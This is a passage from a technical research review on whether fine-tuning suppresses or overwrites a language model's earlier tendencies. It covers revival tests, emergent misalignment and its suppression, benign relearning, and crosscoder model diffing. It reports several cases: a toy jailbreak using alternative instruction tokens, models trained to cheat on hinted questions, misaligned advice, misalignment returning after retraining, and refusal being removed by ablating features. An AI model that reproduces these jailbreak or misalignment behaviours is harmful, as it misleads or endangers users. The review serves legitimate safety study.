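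In one experiment that comes closer to a penalty, Jain and colleagues trained models to give a wrong answer, the number of "b"s, whenever the input asked for the number of "a"s. Reverse fine-tuning brought the correct answer back about as quickly as in the main experiments and faster than in the controls, and probes could still read out the count of "a"s. The wrong answer doesn't require that count, so usefulness alone can't explain why it survived. But both answers require counting, so they may share much of their computation, perhaps more than a polite reply shares with an insult.

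They also report a type of wrapper they call an inhibitor because it prevents the model from using its old capability. It appeared at the highest learning rate in models that could already count both letters, mainly those with the longest pretraining. When the fine-tuning data had no shortcut, pruning partly restored the count of "a". This is consistent with an inhibitor in the sense used here, but also with a strengthened habit of counting "b", and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

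The same artificial language allowed a simple jailbreak. Pretraining used three tokens for the instruction to count, one that appeared with every letter and two that appeared only with "a". After fine-tuning on "b" with the first token, the model could no longer count "a" when given that token. With either of the other two it still counted "a" perfectly, provided that pretraining had often included instructions to count "b". Even when the first token led to a wrong answer, probes could recover the count of "a" from the middle layers. So the counter still ran on those inputs, whereas in a bypass fine-tuning would have stopped it.

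### Tests on larger models

*TuCo* (2025) notes that the wrapper finding comes from synthetic tasks, and proposes a measure of how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response from any large transformer. More recent work has intervened directly in larger models, though with different methods from those of Jain and colleagues.

*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) tests whether a tuned behaviour depends on how the model reads the prompt or on how it writes the answer. A transformer stores vectors for every token it has processed, which its attention heads can use later. These vectors are also called keys and values, but they are activations, unrelated to the MLP weights of the same name. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks. They then had the original model write an answer using the tuned model's stored vectors for the prompt, and vice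 versa. The original models had already been trained to follow instructions, so they are not base models.

Habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly transferred to the original model when it used the tuned model's stored vectors. So did much of the effect of training on bad medical advice. One model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time after this training, and its original version did so 4.8% of the time when it used the tuned model's stored vectors for both prompt and answer. New skills, such as extracting records in a set format, generally did not transfer this way. Loos and Eberle suggest that for the habits, fine-tuning may act like steering that activates behaviour the original model can already express.

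This supports part of the wrapper claim, since the original weights could produce the new behaviour when given the tuned model's prompt vectors. The most relevant case is a tuned model that refused harmless requests. It mostly stopped refusing when given the original model's prompt vectors, so its own weights could still produce answers. But at higher learning rates, or when training changed all the weights instead of adding small matrices to frozen ones, the tuned weights could often produce the habits without the altered prompt vectors.

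A second study, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), follows one tendency through several stages of training. Models often abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B." In three models, resetting eight attention heads to the activations they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches, compared with at most 8% for random sets of heads.

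Most of the base models already followed misleading hints in plain text. They seemed not to in chat format only because they rarely answered correctly there, which left few correct answers for a hint to change. Training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with misleading hints, was enough to make a Llama base model follow hints in chat as often as the fully fine-tuned version did. A tendency can therefore look absent from a model because the researcher tested it in an unfamiliar format.

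Gupta and colleagues also copied the base model's weights for these heads into tuned models, including the weights that determine where a head attends and what it outputs. The tuned models' response to hints barely changed, so the difference between base and tuned models doesn't lie in those weights, although the copied heads still received their input from tuned layers. In a later comparison, they swapped attention patterns between models saved before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Swapping the patterns in six middle layers, just below the heads that attend to the hinted answer, moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's sensitivity to suggested answers.

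The pattern resembles a bypass in reverse, with changes in earlier layers altering how strongly the model uses a mechanism it already had. However, in one model, some of the random control layers initially had as large an effect because they included a layer that passes the hint on. The comparison held up only after the researchers excluded that layer. The circuit also plays only a modest role outside multiple-choice questions. The study includes models with up to 70 billion parameters, but the final stage changed the 70-billion model's weights so little that its result provides almost no evidence about scale.

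*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) also concludes that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing structure. In Qwen2.5 and Llama-2, different rounds of fine-tuning from the same base model changed the activations of largely the same channels for a given ability. However, fine-tuning could affect the same channels each time and still alter what they compute.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) argues that earlier circuit studies may not apply when a model starts out poor at a task and has to learn it, which agrees with Loos and Eberle's results for new skills. Zhao and colleagues compared base and tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that the activations differ mostly in the final layers. They interpret this as new information overwriting old features there, but a wrapper late in the network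 would produce the same pattern in their similarity scores.

The kind of training may also matter. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning for teaching scientific question-answering to a model with 3 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning taught the task faster but disrupted more of the existing circuits and caused more forgetting. A capability may therefore be more likely to survive reinforcement learning intact, even if both methods produce models that give the same answers.

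## Does a small change bring the tendency back?

Jain and colleagues' models relearned to count "a" faster than a model that had never learned it. Many studies use this kind of test, called revival, which checks whether a small change to the model brings back a missing tendency or ability. Revival is popular because researchers can use it without knowing where the producer or the inhibitor is. They reason that if a change was too small to teach the tendency, most of the tendency must still have been there.

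The argument depends on what counts as small, and on whether "still there" means suppressed.

### Steps, distance and information

One way to measure smallness is to compare the number of training steps needed to bring the tendency back with the number a never-taught reference needs to learn it:

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn / steps to learn from nothing)

Suppose a polite model needs 50 steps of training on insults before it insults people as often as its base model did, and a never-taught model needs 400. The savings are 1 − 50/400 = 0.875. If the never-taught model needs only 60 steps, the savings fall to 0.17, even though the polite model still needs 50. Savings of zero mean that having once had the tendency made no difference to the number of steps needed, and negative savings mean that relearning took longer than learning.

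*Lost but not erased* (2026) counts steps in this way for speech models that had switched from one language to another. It retrains them on the first language, tests them every 100 steps and estimates when they reach a chosen accuracy threshold. The threshold is arbitrary, and a different one could give different savings. The paper also swaps blocks of layers between these models and comparison models before retraining, to find out which layers hold the advantage.

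The reference should match the tuned model in everything except the tendency. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) tests associations between a query and an answer. A model relearned old associations faster than it learned new ones, by an average of 0.177 nats (0.69 nats is a factor of two). It had seen the old and new queries equally often, but had only practised answering the old ones. When the new associations used queries it had practised with a different answer, the advantage was still 0.171 nats, so practice alone doesn't explain it. For insults, a similar reference would be a model trained on just as many replies to hostile prompts, none of them insulting.

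An image classifier that recovers a class after unlearning might seem to have kept it all along, unless it is compared with a network that was never trained on that class. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes such reference networks, retrained from scratch without one class, which scored 0% on it. A relearning method raised their accuracy to between 19.6% and 89.4% on CIFAR-10, and to between 72% and 100% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, networks that had learned the class and then unlearned it with a method called SCRUB reached only 1.4% to 65.3%.

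A second measure is how far the weights move:

relative distance = ‖revived weights − tuned weights‖ / ‖taught weights − never-taught weights‖

The numerator is how far the weights move when the tendency is revived, and the denominator is how far they move when the reference model is taught it. This ratio can give a different result from the step count, since ten steps at a high learning rate may move the weights further than a thousand at a low one. A short distance is also less surprising if fine-tuning barely moved the weights, as with DPO on GPT-2 medium. The base model, which produces toxic text, is then nearby whatever training did to the producer.

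The third measure is how much information the new training data contains about the tendency. If it contains none, it can't have taught the tendency. This is easiest to check for arbitrary facts, because a list of other people's names contains no information about an invented author's name. It is much harder to check for tendencies, because a model that can already write insults needs very little information to start writing them, and training data can encourage a behaviour without containing any examples of it.

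### Extinction in animals

Psychologists have made the same inference about animals. A rat that repeatedly hears a tone followed by a shock learns to freeze at the tone. If the tone then keeps sounding without a shock, the freezing fades, which is called extinction. A classical theory, the Rescorla-Wagner model, predicts that extinction erases the association between tone and shock. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers widely accept that this is wrong, because the response can return in several ways:

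- In spontaneous recovery, it returns after time has passed.
- In reinstatement, it returns after the animal receives a shock without the tone.
- In renewal, it returns when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened, for example by going back to where it first learned the association.

None of these changes gives the animal new evidence that the tone predicts a shock, so they count as small by the third measure. In a language model, the closest equivalent of renewal is a new style of prompt, and the closest equivalent of reinstatement is a little more training on the original material. Further training on something unrelated is a rough equivalent of spontaneous recovery, since a model's weights don't change with time alone.

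Testing for one kind of return can't replace testing for the others. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf* cites experiments in which damage to the fornix, a bundle of nerve fibres, abolished reinstatement but not renewal or spontaneous recovery. Damage to the hippocampus could abolish renewal but not reinstatement.

Researchers also disagree about what it means when a response fails to return. *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans* treats a failed recovery test as a sign that the original memory was impaired. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, mice that had spent five minutes in an open arena two hours before a special extinction session showed none of the three kinds of return. The study attributes this to a persistent memory of extinction,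 so the old fear could still exist but be lastingly inhibited. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* bases the case for inhibition on both the return of fear and studies of the brain circuits that inhibit it.

### Training on the original material again

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, ran an experiment similar to reinstatement. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, it suggested expired medications to a bored user. An automated judge rated 29.5% of its answers as misaligned. The researchers suppressed this behaviour in several ways and then trained the models on insecure code again. They also trained the original model, which had not been through the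 first round, on the same code. That model serves as a never-taught reference, though for a behaviour that came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

| Starting model | Misaligned answers at the start | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Suppressed by training it to recognise its own text | 5.2% | 14.1% | 25.7% |
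| Suppressed with secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| Suppressed with safe answers (supervised fine-tuning) | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Suppressed by raising its error on insecure code | 4.3% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Suppressed with corrections to half-finished bad answers (Prefix-SFT) | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Suppressed with GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Suppressed with PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

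GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. PEARL, which He and colleagues introduce, also makes the model continue from partway through a misaligned answer, so that it learns to recover.

After supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, misalignment rose from 3.8% to 14.8%, which looks like a revival. But the original model reached 13.3% after only 2,000 examples. Interpolating between the published figures for 12,000 and 18,000 examples, the suppressed model needed about 15,300 to reach the same level. Counting examples instead of steps, the savings are

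1 − 15,300/2,000 ≈ −6.7

The original model learned the behaviour several times faster than the suppressed model relearned it, so the behaviour's return is no evidence that it had survived. The insecure code contains no harmful advice to bored users, but training on it made the original model misbehave, so judging the data by its topic would also have been misleading.

Negative savings don't prove that the behaviour was erased either. Suppression training may leave the mechanism that produces the behaviour intact while also making the model more resistant to learning it. Savings reflect both effects, so they can be negative even when the mechanism survives. A better reference would be a copy of the original model that was never misaligned but went through the same suppression training. If the suppressed model then became misaligned faster than this reference, something from its first round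 of training on insecure code probably survived.

He and colleagues' second experiment used a narrower behaviour. They trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, for example a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had chosen it. They then measured how often a model switched to the hinted answer on questions it answered correctly without the hint. GPT-OSS-20B switched 26.1% of the time before this training and 70.3% after it.

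| Method | After suppression | After 500 more cheating examples | After 2,000 | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | not reported |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL held up best here, but not in the smaller Qwen3-4B. In that model, PEARL and supervised fine-tuning both gave about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, and supervised fine-tuning held up better after 2,000. He and colleagues suggest this was because the supervised fine-tuning examples could target the hint directly. How well suppression holds up therefore depends on the model and the behaviour as well as the method.

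### Training on something unrelated

The reasoning examples in the last column weren't chosen to teach cheating, yet the switching rate roughly doubled for each of the three methods. This is better evidence that something survived, though perhaps not the cheating that He and colleagues had trained in. All three rates stayed well below the original model's 26.1%, so the suppressed models may only have recovered some of that model's ordinary willingness to follow hints.

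Unrelated training doesn't always bring the unwanted behaviour back. In the models that had learned insecure code, it left misalignment almost unchanged or reduced it, from 3.6% to 0.9% after supervised fine-tuning. GRPO alone failed to suppress the unwanted behaviour in Qwen3-4B, and the model still switched to the hinted answer 74.8% of the time. The reasoning examples then lowered this to 5.2%.

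*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) makes a more general claim, that language models are elastic and tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. It measures how well a model compresses different kinds of text, which reflects how well the model predicts them. According to its theory, the more a model was trained on one kind of text, the less a disturbance such as further training should change its compression of that text. Pretraining uses far more text than alignment training, so the model should forget alignment first. The paper reports that the effect grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. It also states that the theory relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and that cost prevented a systematic test across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

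In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found no such drift. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI, then asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. On the main set of questions, a model pretrained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a model whose data had most AI-related text filtered out and 9% for one whose data included extra documents about well-behaved AIs. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

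Tice and colleagues next trained the models on about 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models generally kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of fine-tuning. Pretraining had used about 550 billion tokens and supervised fine-tuning about 4 billion. If elasticity were simply inversely proportional to dataset size, the fit to the fine-tuning data should have changed over a hundred times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

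This counts against the idea that any further training will pull a model back to its pretrained tendencies. But the additional training may have been too similar to the original fine-tuning to undo much of it, because the original also included multiple-choice questions from the same source in chat format, and the Python examples came from the same family of datasets as its main mixture. The study used one training run per condition, and the pull may be stronger in larger models. The two studies also measure different things, and a model could become worse at predicting its fine-tuning data while still choosing the same actions.

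### Sentence form and topic

Unlearned facts can also return after training on harmless text, which researchers call benign relearning. On an earlier benchmark, more came back when the text was closer in topic to the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, point out that the benchmark's text sets differed in size, so the models trained for more steps on some than on others. When they used equal numbers of steps and compared the best score at any step, most of the advantage of the closer text disappeared. On a Harry Potter benchmark, meaningless filler text ("Lorem ipsum") brought back about as much as descriptions of Harry Potter.

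That result is striking by the information measure, but the scores depend on how much a model's answers overlap in wording with the base model's. A model damaged by unlearning might score higher just because it has started writing normal sentences again.

In Yoon and colleagues' main experiment, Llama-2-7B had learned about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. To pass the test, the model must give the exact full name of an author born in a given place on a given date, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. One set of retraining questions covers other facts about the ten authors, such as where they were born. The other set is about the full names of different authors and uses almost the same wording as the test.

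To compare the form of two sentences, they count the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sentence

"Born in Rome" and "Born in Oslo" both have 12 characters and differ by four edits, so their similarity is 1 − 4/12 ≈ 0.67. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the questions about other authors and 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

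The questions about other authors consistently brought back more of the forgotten names, even though only the questions about the same authors could contain those names. In one case, after 50 steps of unlearning with a method that raises the error on the forgotten answers, the questions about other authors recovered names within a few steps, while the questions about the same authors recovered nothing. A model that had never been taught the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti could hardly work it out from the names of other authors, so their recovery is unusually strong evidence that the forgotten names had survived.

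Yoon and colleagues trace this to the wording of the answers, which nearly all begin with a phrase like "The full name of the author is". During unlearning, the average loss on these stock phrases rose faster than the loss on the names. Unlearning had mainly made the usual opening less likely, and training on similar sentences restored it. When they paraphrased the questions to be forgotten before unlearning, the average similarity fell from 0.45 to 0.22, and after 50 unlearning steps the names no longer came back in this test. The paraphrases may have made the model lose the names, or may only have stopped this kind of training from bringing them back.

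Safety training methods such as DPO were much more vulnerable to this kind of retraining than unlearning methods. If a polite model has mainly learned to open its replies differently, retraining it on ordinary text with the old openings could bring back insults, even if that text contains none. But the return of an insult is weaker evidence than the return of a name, which a model is very unlikely to guess. The insult doesn't have to match an earlier one, and the model might have learned to write it during the retraining.

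### A new route to the old behaviour

A returning behaviour may not even come from the mechanism that originally produced it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice, which again caused emergent misalignment. Using a sparse autoencoder at layer 20, they found 20 features that could cause misaligned answers in the original model and reduce them in the misaligned one. They then repeated the fine-tuning from the original model, adding a penalty to the loss whenever one of these features moved further in the misaligned direction than in the original. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

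λ · Σ max(0, tuned activation − original activation)²

averaged over tokens, where λ sets its strength. For features that fall with misalignment, the difference is reversed. After one pass through the data, a strong penalty had cut misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were incoherent. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties.

Freezing all the layers after layer 20 didn't prevent this, so it didn't require changes in those layers. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with the original model's for each token the model wrote removed the misalignment. A second search found new features at layer 20 that could influence misalignment, and penalising both sets kept it lower. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the earlier layers had learned another way to represent whatever the blocked features had conveyed.

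The model was still training on the data that causes misalignment, so this isn't a revival in the strict sense. But retraining a polite model on insults could similarly build a second mechanism for producing insults while the first stays inactive or damaged. A researcher can check this by disabling the original mechanism in the revived model. If the insults continue, they don't depend on that mechanism.

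### Revival and the toy models

Even when the part of the model that originally produced the tendency starts producing it again, we may not be able to tell from the speed of its return whether it had been suppressed or overwritten. Training changes a weight more when a small adjustment to it would lower the loss more. In the overwritten toy model, the neuron's activation is 2 and its value per unit is 0. Raising that value by 0.1 raises the margin in favour of the insult by 0.2, so training can readily rebuild the overwritten value.

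In the bypassed model, the value is intact but the activation is 0, so adjusting the value has no effect (0.1 × 0 = 0). If the neuron's input is clearly negative and its activation function turns all negative inputs into exactly zero, small changes to its key or to earlier layers have no effect either. Training then gets no signal to switch the neuron back on and would have to bring the insult back another way, for example by lowering the polite word's score. The overwritten producer could therefore return sooner than the suppressed one. This contrast would usually be weaker, because most current models use activation functions that leave a small signal and a real tendency depends on many neurons.

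A quick revival shows that weights close to the tuned model's produce the tendency. If savings are also positive against a well-matched reference, the model's history left something useful behind. That could be an intact producer or the part of an overwritten one that still detects when to act. A revival doesn't require an inhibitor, since the bypassed, outcompeted and overwritten toy models can all start insulting again without one.

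Comparing the weights before and after the retraining that revived the insults would help show whether the tendency had been suppressed or overwritten. If the component that produced the insults hardly changed, and disabling it stops them again, retraining must have undone something elsewhere, so the tendency was suppressed. If retraining had to rebuild that component's weights, the tendency was at least partly overwritten. To show that an inhibitor was active, researchers would still need to ablate it in the fine-tuned model without retraining.

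## Have the base model's features been rewritten?

The tests so far can detect a tendency that has survived, but a negative result doesn't show that the tendency is gone. To establish overwriting, a researcher has to find a feature that helped the base model write insults and show that fine-tuning removed or changed it.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe what such a change could look like. They treat a feature as a vector φ, whose direction and length show how a layer encodes it. They then measure how cleanly a weighted sum of the layer's activations could recover the feature, given all the others stored alongside it:

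C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1. If two features of length 1 have a cosine of 0.6 with each other and are at right angles to the rest, each scores 1 / (1 + 0.36) ≈ 0.74. If one of them shrinks to half its length, its score drops to 0.41. Later layers can't repair either the overlap or the shrinkage. A feature can also change direction but stay distinct from the others, while later layers keep reading the old direction. Retraining only those layers would then restore what the model had lost.

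In one simplified model, training leaves a feature untouched if it is never active on the new examples, and changes it most if it is active but now points to a different answer. Fine-tuning on recipes should therefore barely affect an insult feature, apart from slowly shrinking it through weight decay, a common training setting that pulls weights towards zero. Penalising insults directly should be more likely to change the feature, but DPO left the toxic value vectors in GPT-2 medium almost unchanged.

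### One dictionary for two models

To look for lost features, researchers have to match features between the base and tuned models. Separate sparse autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one doesn't correspond to feature 500 in the other. A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for both models.

The researcher runs both models on the same text and saves their residual streams at one layer. An encoder reads the two streams together and gives each dictionary entry j a single activation f_j, which is zero for nearly all entries. Each entry also has two decoder vectors, one per model, which rebuild the two streams separately:

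base stream ≈ Σ f_j · d_j(base) + constant

tuned stream ≈ Σ f_j · d_j(tuned) + constant

Both sums use the same activations, so differences between the models have to appear in the decoder vectors. If an entry doesn't help rebuild the tuned model's stream, its decoder vector for that model should shrink to zero.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare the lengths of the two vectors with

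Δ = ½ · [ (tuned length − base length) / longer length + 1 ]

They call an entry base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, tuned-only if it is at least 0.9, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A base-only entry's tuned vector is therefore at most a fifth as long as its base vector. For shared entries, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that the distribution of cosines between the two vectors peaked near 1 but extended to negative values. They interpret a difference in direction as the two models using the same feature differently.

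If the base model has a feature for insults and the fine-tuned model doesn't, that would suggest that fine-tuning removed it. If both models have the feature but its vector points in a different direction after fine-tuning, that would suggest that fine-tuning rewrote it. If the vector has the same length and direction in both models, that would be consistent with suppression.

### Features that only look lost

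The original crosscoders kept activations sparse by adding an L1 penalty to the loss:

λ · Σ f_j · (base length + tuned length)

Minder and colleagues showed that this penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both have it. They studied features that seemed new in the tuned model, but the penalty applies equally to both models, so it can also make a base model's feature look lost when it has survived fine-tuning.

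They call the first error **Complete Shrinkage**. Suppose an insult feature adds a vector of length 2 to the base model's stream and one of length 0.5 to the tuned model's, and that its entry has an activation of 1 whenever the feature is present. For each model, the crosscoder chooses a decoder length b that minimises the squared error plus the penalty:

(true length − b)² + λb

The best length for each vector is its true length minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 1.2, the base vector gets a length of 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. The tuned vector gets zero, because 0.5 is less than 0.6. Δ is then 0 and the feature counts as base-only, although the tuned model still has it at a quarter of its strength in the base model.

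The second error, **Latent Decoupling**, can occur even if the feature hasn't changed. Suppose its vector has length 2 in both models. One shared entry adds λ × (2 + 2) = 4λ to the loss. A base-only entry and a tuned-only entry that fire together add λ × (2 + 0) + λ × (0 + 2), which is also 4λ, and they rebuild both streams equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared entry. If the feature also fires in only the base model on some inputs and only the tuned model on others, an accurate description takes three entries (one shared and one for each model alone), while the misleading description takes only two.

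To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues use a check called Latent Scaling. It takes the decoder vector from the model that appears to have the feature and finds the multiplier β that best fits it to a target y in each model:

minimise Σ ‖ β · f_j · d_j − y ‖² over all inputs

The result is the multiplier for the model that seems to lack the feature, divided by the multiplier for the other model. For shrinkage, y is the part of each stream that the other entries don't explain. In the first example the ratio is 0.5/2 = 0.25, which matches the quarter of the feature that remains. For decoupling, y is the crosscoder's full reconstruction of each stream. In the second example the ratio is 1, because the twin entry supplies the same vector. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly exclusive only if the shrinkage ratio is below 0.2 and the decoupling ratio is below 0.5, so neither example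 qualifies.

To fix this, they replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in a batch of inputs, an average of 100 per input in their experiment. Without a penalty on length, training no longer pushes short vectors to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a feature into two entries that fire together, because the pair uses two of the limited activations instead of one. They trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder, each with 73,728 entries, on the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version.

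| Class | Entries with the L1 penalty | Entries with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Tuned-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

The crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty makes it look as if chat training removed more than 1,400 features from this layer. Most of its tuned-only entries failed the Latent Scaling check, and the results were similar in two Llama models. It also contained 109 pairs of a base-only and a tuned-only entry that pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two entries fired mainly on different inputs, so chat training may have changed when the model uses some concepts without changing how it encodes them.

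But five may underestimate the number of features lost. BatchTopK favours shared entries, because an entry that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, more than an exclusive entry that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. A feature that has shrunk to half its length has a Δ of 0.25 and belongs to none of the classes. BatchTopK can also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested crosscoders on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Two BatchTopK versions found features related to the fine-tuning in only five and four of the models, while a design that reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the base and fine-tuned models found such features in all ten.

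The angles also depend on the kind of crosscoder. The two models' vectors had a cosine above 0.9 in 90% of shared entries with the L1 penalty, but in only 61% with BatchTopK. The lower figure could mean that fine-tuning rewrote a large share of the features. However, each entry has a single activation for both models, so it might combine two different features that fire on the same inputs. Comparing the base model with one tuned on unrelated text would show how large an angle is normal. Minder and colleagues concentrated on the tuned-only entries and left the other two classes largely unexplored.

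### Where in the network the feature disappears

A crosscoder compares residual-stream activations, not the weights that produce them, so even a correctly classified base-only feature doesn't prove that fine-tuning overwrote the weights behind it. In the inhibited toy model, the push towards the insult is missing from the residual stream after the inhibitor, just as it would be if fine-tuning had erased the neuron's value vector.

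The table shows how a perfect crosscoder would classify the features in each toy model at three depths.

| State | Feature that triggers the neuron | Push towards the insult, just after the neuron | Push towards the insult, after the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibited | shared | shared | base-only |
| Bypassed | base-only | base-only | base-only |
| Outcompeted | shared | shared | shared |
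| Overwritten | shared | base-only | base-only |

At the last layer alone, the push looks lost in three of the four models, although two of them have only suppressed it. Comparing all three depths distinguishes all four models. Real networks won't always show such a clear pattern. In GPT-2 medium, for example, DPO made the toxic neurons less active through thousands of small shifts, which may not have removed any recognisable trigger.

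An entry's vector can also turn even though the tuned model has kept the old vector in full. Suppose the tuned model still writes the old insult vector, of length 1, but now always adds a refusal vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The entry's tuned vector is the sum of the two, so it points 45° away from the base vector and has a cosine of 0.71 with it. A researcher can check for this by projecting the tuned vector onto the base vector. The projection here has a length of 1, whereas it would be 0.71 if the old vector had turned by 45° without changing length.

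A similar effect may explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers of base-only and tuned-only features, with the interpretable ones in both groups firing in similar contexts. This would be a strange coincidence if fine-tuning had removed the base-only features and added the tuned-only ones. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may have slightly changed when these features fire or which others they fire with, so the crosscoder learned a separate version for each model. In a simulation, features that rarely fired in both models at once did appear as exclusive to one model, in equal numbers for each. However, an independent crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B had 98 base-only features and 265 tuned-only ones.

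### Evidence of lost and altered features

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Drift* that most of this research is about what fine-tuning adds. They propose that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire. To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders on the base versions of six models and applied them to the chat versions. The share of variance left unexplained rose by only about 7% to 8%, and most of the increase came from switching from web text to chat, not from switching models.

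This is evidence that fine-tuning did not add many features, but only weak evidence about whether it removed any. If a base model had 100 features and its tuned version kept 90 of them, the base dictionary would still describe the tuned model perfectly, and ten of its entries would never fire.

Galichin and colleagues also looked at tokens where the two models' activations differed clearly, roughly 13% to 17% of the total. They divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. If each model has 100 active features and they share 50, the result is 50/150 ≈ 0.33. The measured values ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so on these tokens many base features had stopped firing and others had taken their place. A feature that stops firing on some inputs may still be available on others, as in a bypass.

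They found that such changes help cause the model to refuse harmful requests. From the base dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they chose the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful instructions, compared with harmless ones, in the chat model. Removing a direction built from these features lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. When they used the base model's activations to choose 64 features by the same rule, the share fell only to about 70%. The two sets had five features in common. Fine-tuning had therefore given existing features a new role, but the study doesn't establish what happened to the other 59 features that responded to harmful instructions in the base model.

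*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some features weakened. The team trained one dictionary on activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and its checkpoints during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the output. Features for layout and arithmetic symbols became more active, while features for the objects and units in a problem became less active. A lower average activation doesn't show that the model has lost a feature. The starting model had also already been through instruction tuning, so the study doesn't measure changes from the base model.

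The type of training may also matter. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained a crosscoder on three versions of a Qwen model and found many features strongly specific to the supervised fine-tuned version, but far fewer specific to the reinforcement-learned version.

An autoencoder trained on the base model can make a feature that has changed direction look like one that has weakened. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies the original model's autoencoder to fine-tuned versions and argues that any change in its output reflects a real change in the model. That is reasonable, but the output may not show what kind of change occurred. If a feature rotates by 60° without changing length, an encoder that reads the old direction measures half the original activation, just as it would if the feature had kept its direction and shrunk by half. This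 problem may be worst in late layers. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), autoencoders trained on a base diffusion language model worked well on its instruction-tuned version except at the deepest layer tested.

Unlearning is a better place to look for losses, since it aims to cause them. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained BatchTopK crosscoders on three language models before and after the models unlearned hazardous knowledge. As forgetting increased, the decoder vectors became shorter. Kassem and colleagues interpret this as base features being "progressively suppressed or removed", but the lengths don't distinguish suppression from removal. They also report that retraining on examples that strongly activate the affected features partly reversed the side effects, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

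The clearest evidence of actual loss comes from an image classifier. Masip and colleagues trained a vision transformer on five pairs of image classes in sequence, and its accuracy on earlier pairs fell. They used a crosscoder to find the five most important features for each pair and saw the features' vectors shorten as training continued. To test whether accuracy fell only because the final classifier was reading the wrong directions, they built a new one from the features' current vectors, weighted by their original importance. Accuracy recovered for the first pair but only marginally for the others, so most of the loss seemed to come from the vectors shortening.

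This experiment goes further than counting base-only features because it repairs the reading step and checks whether the ability returns. But it is small and limited to images, and Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary. They haven't tested how much the results depend on the particular crosscoder, and the new classifier used only a few features, so it may have missed information that was still there.

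### Features that exist and features that matter

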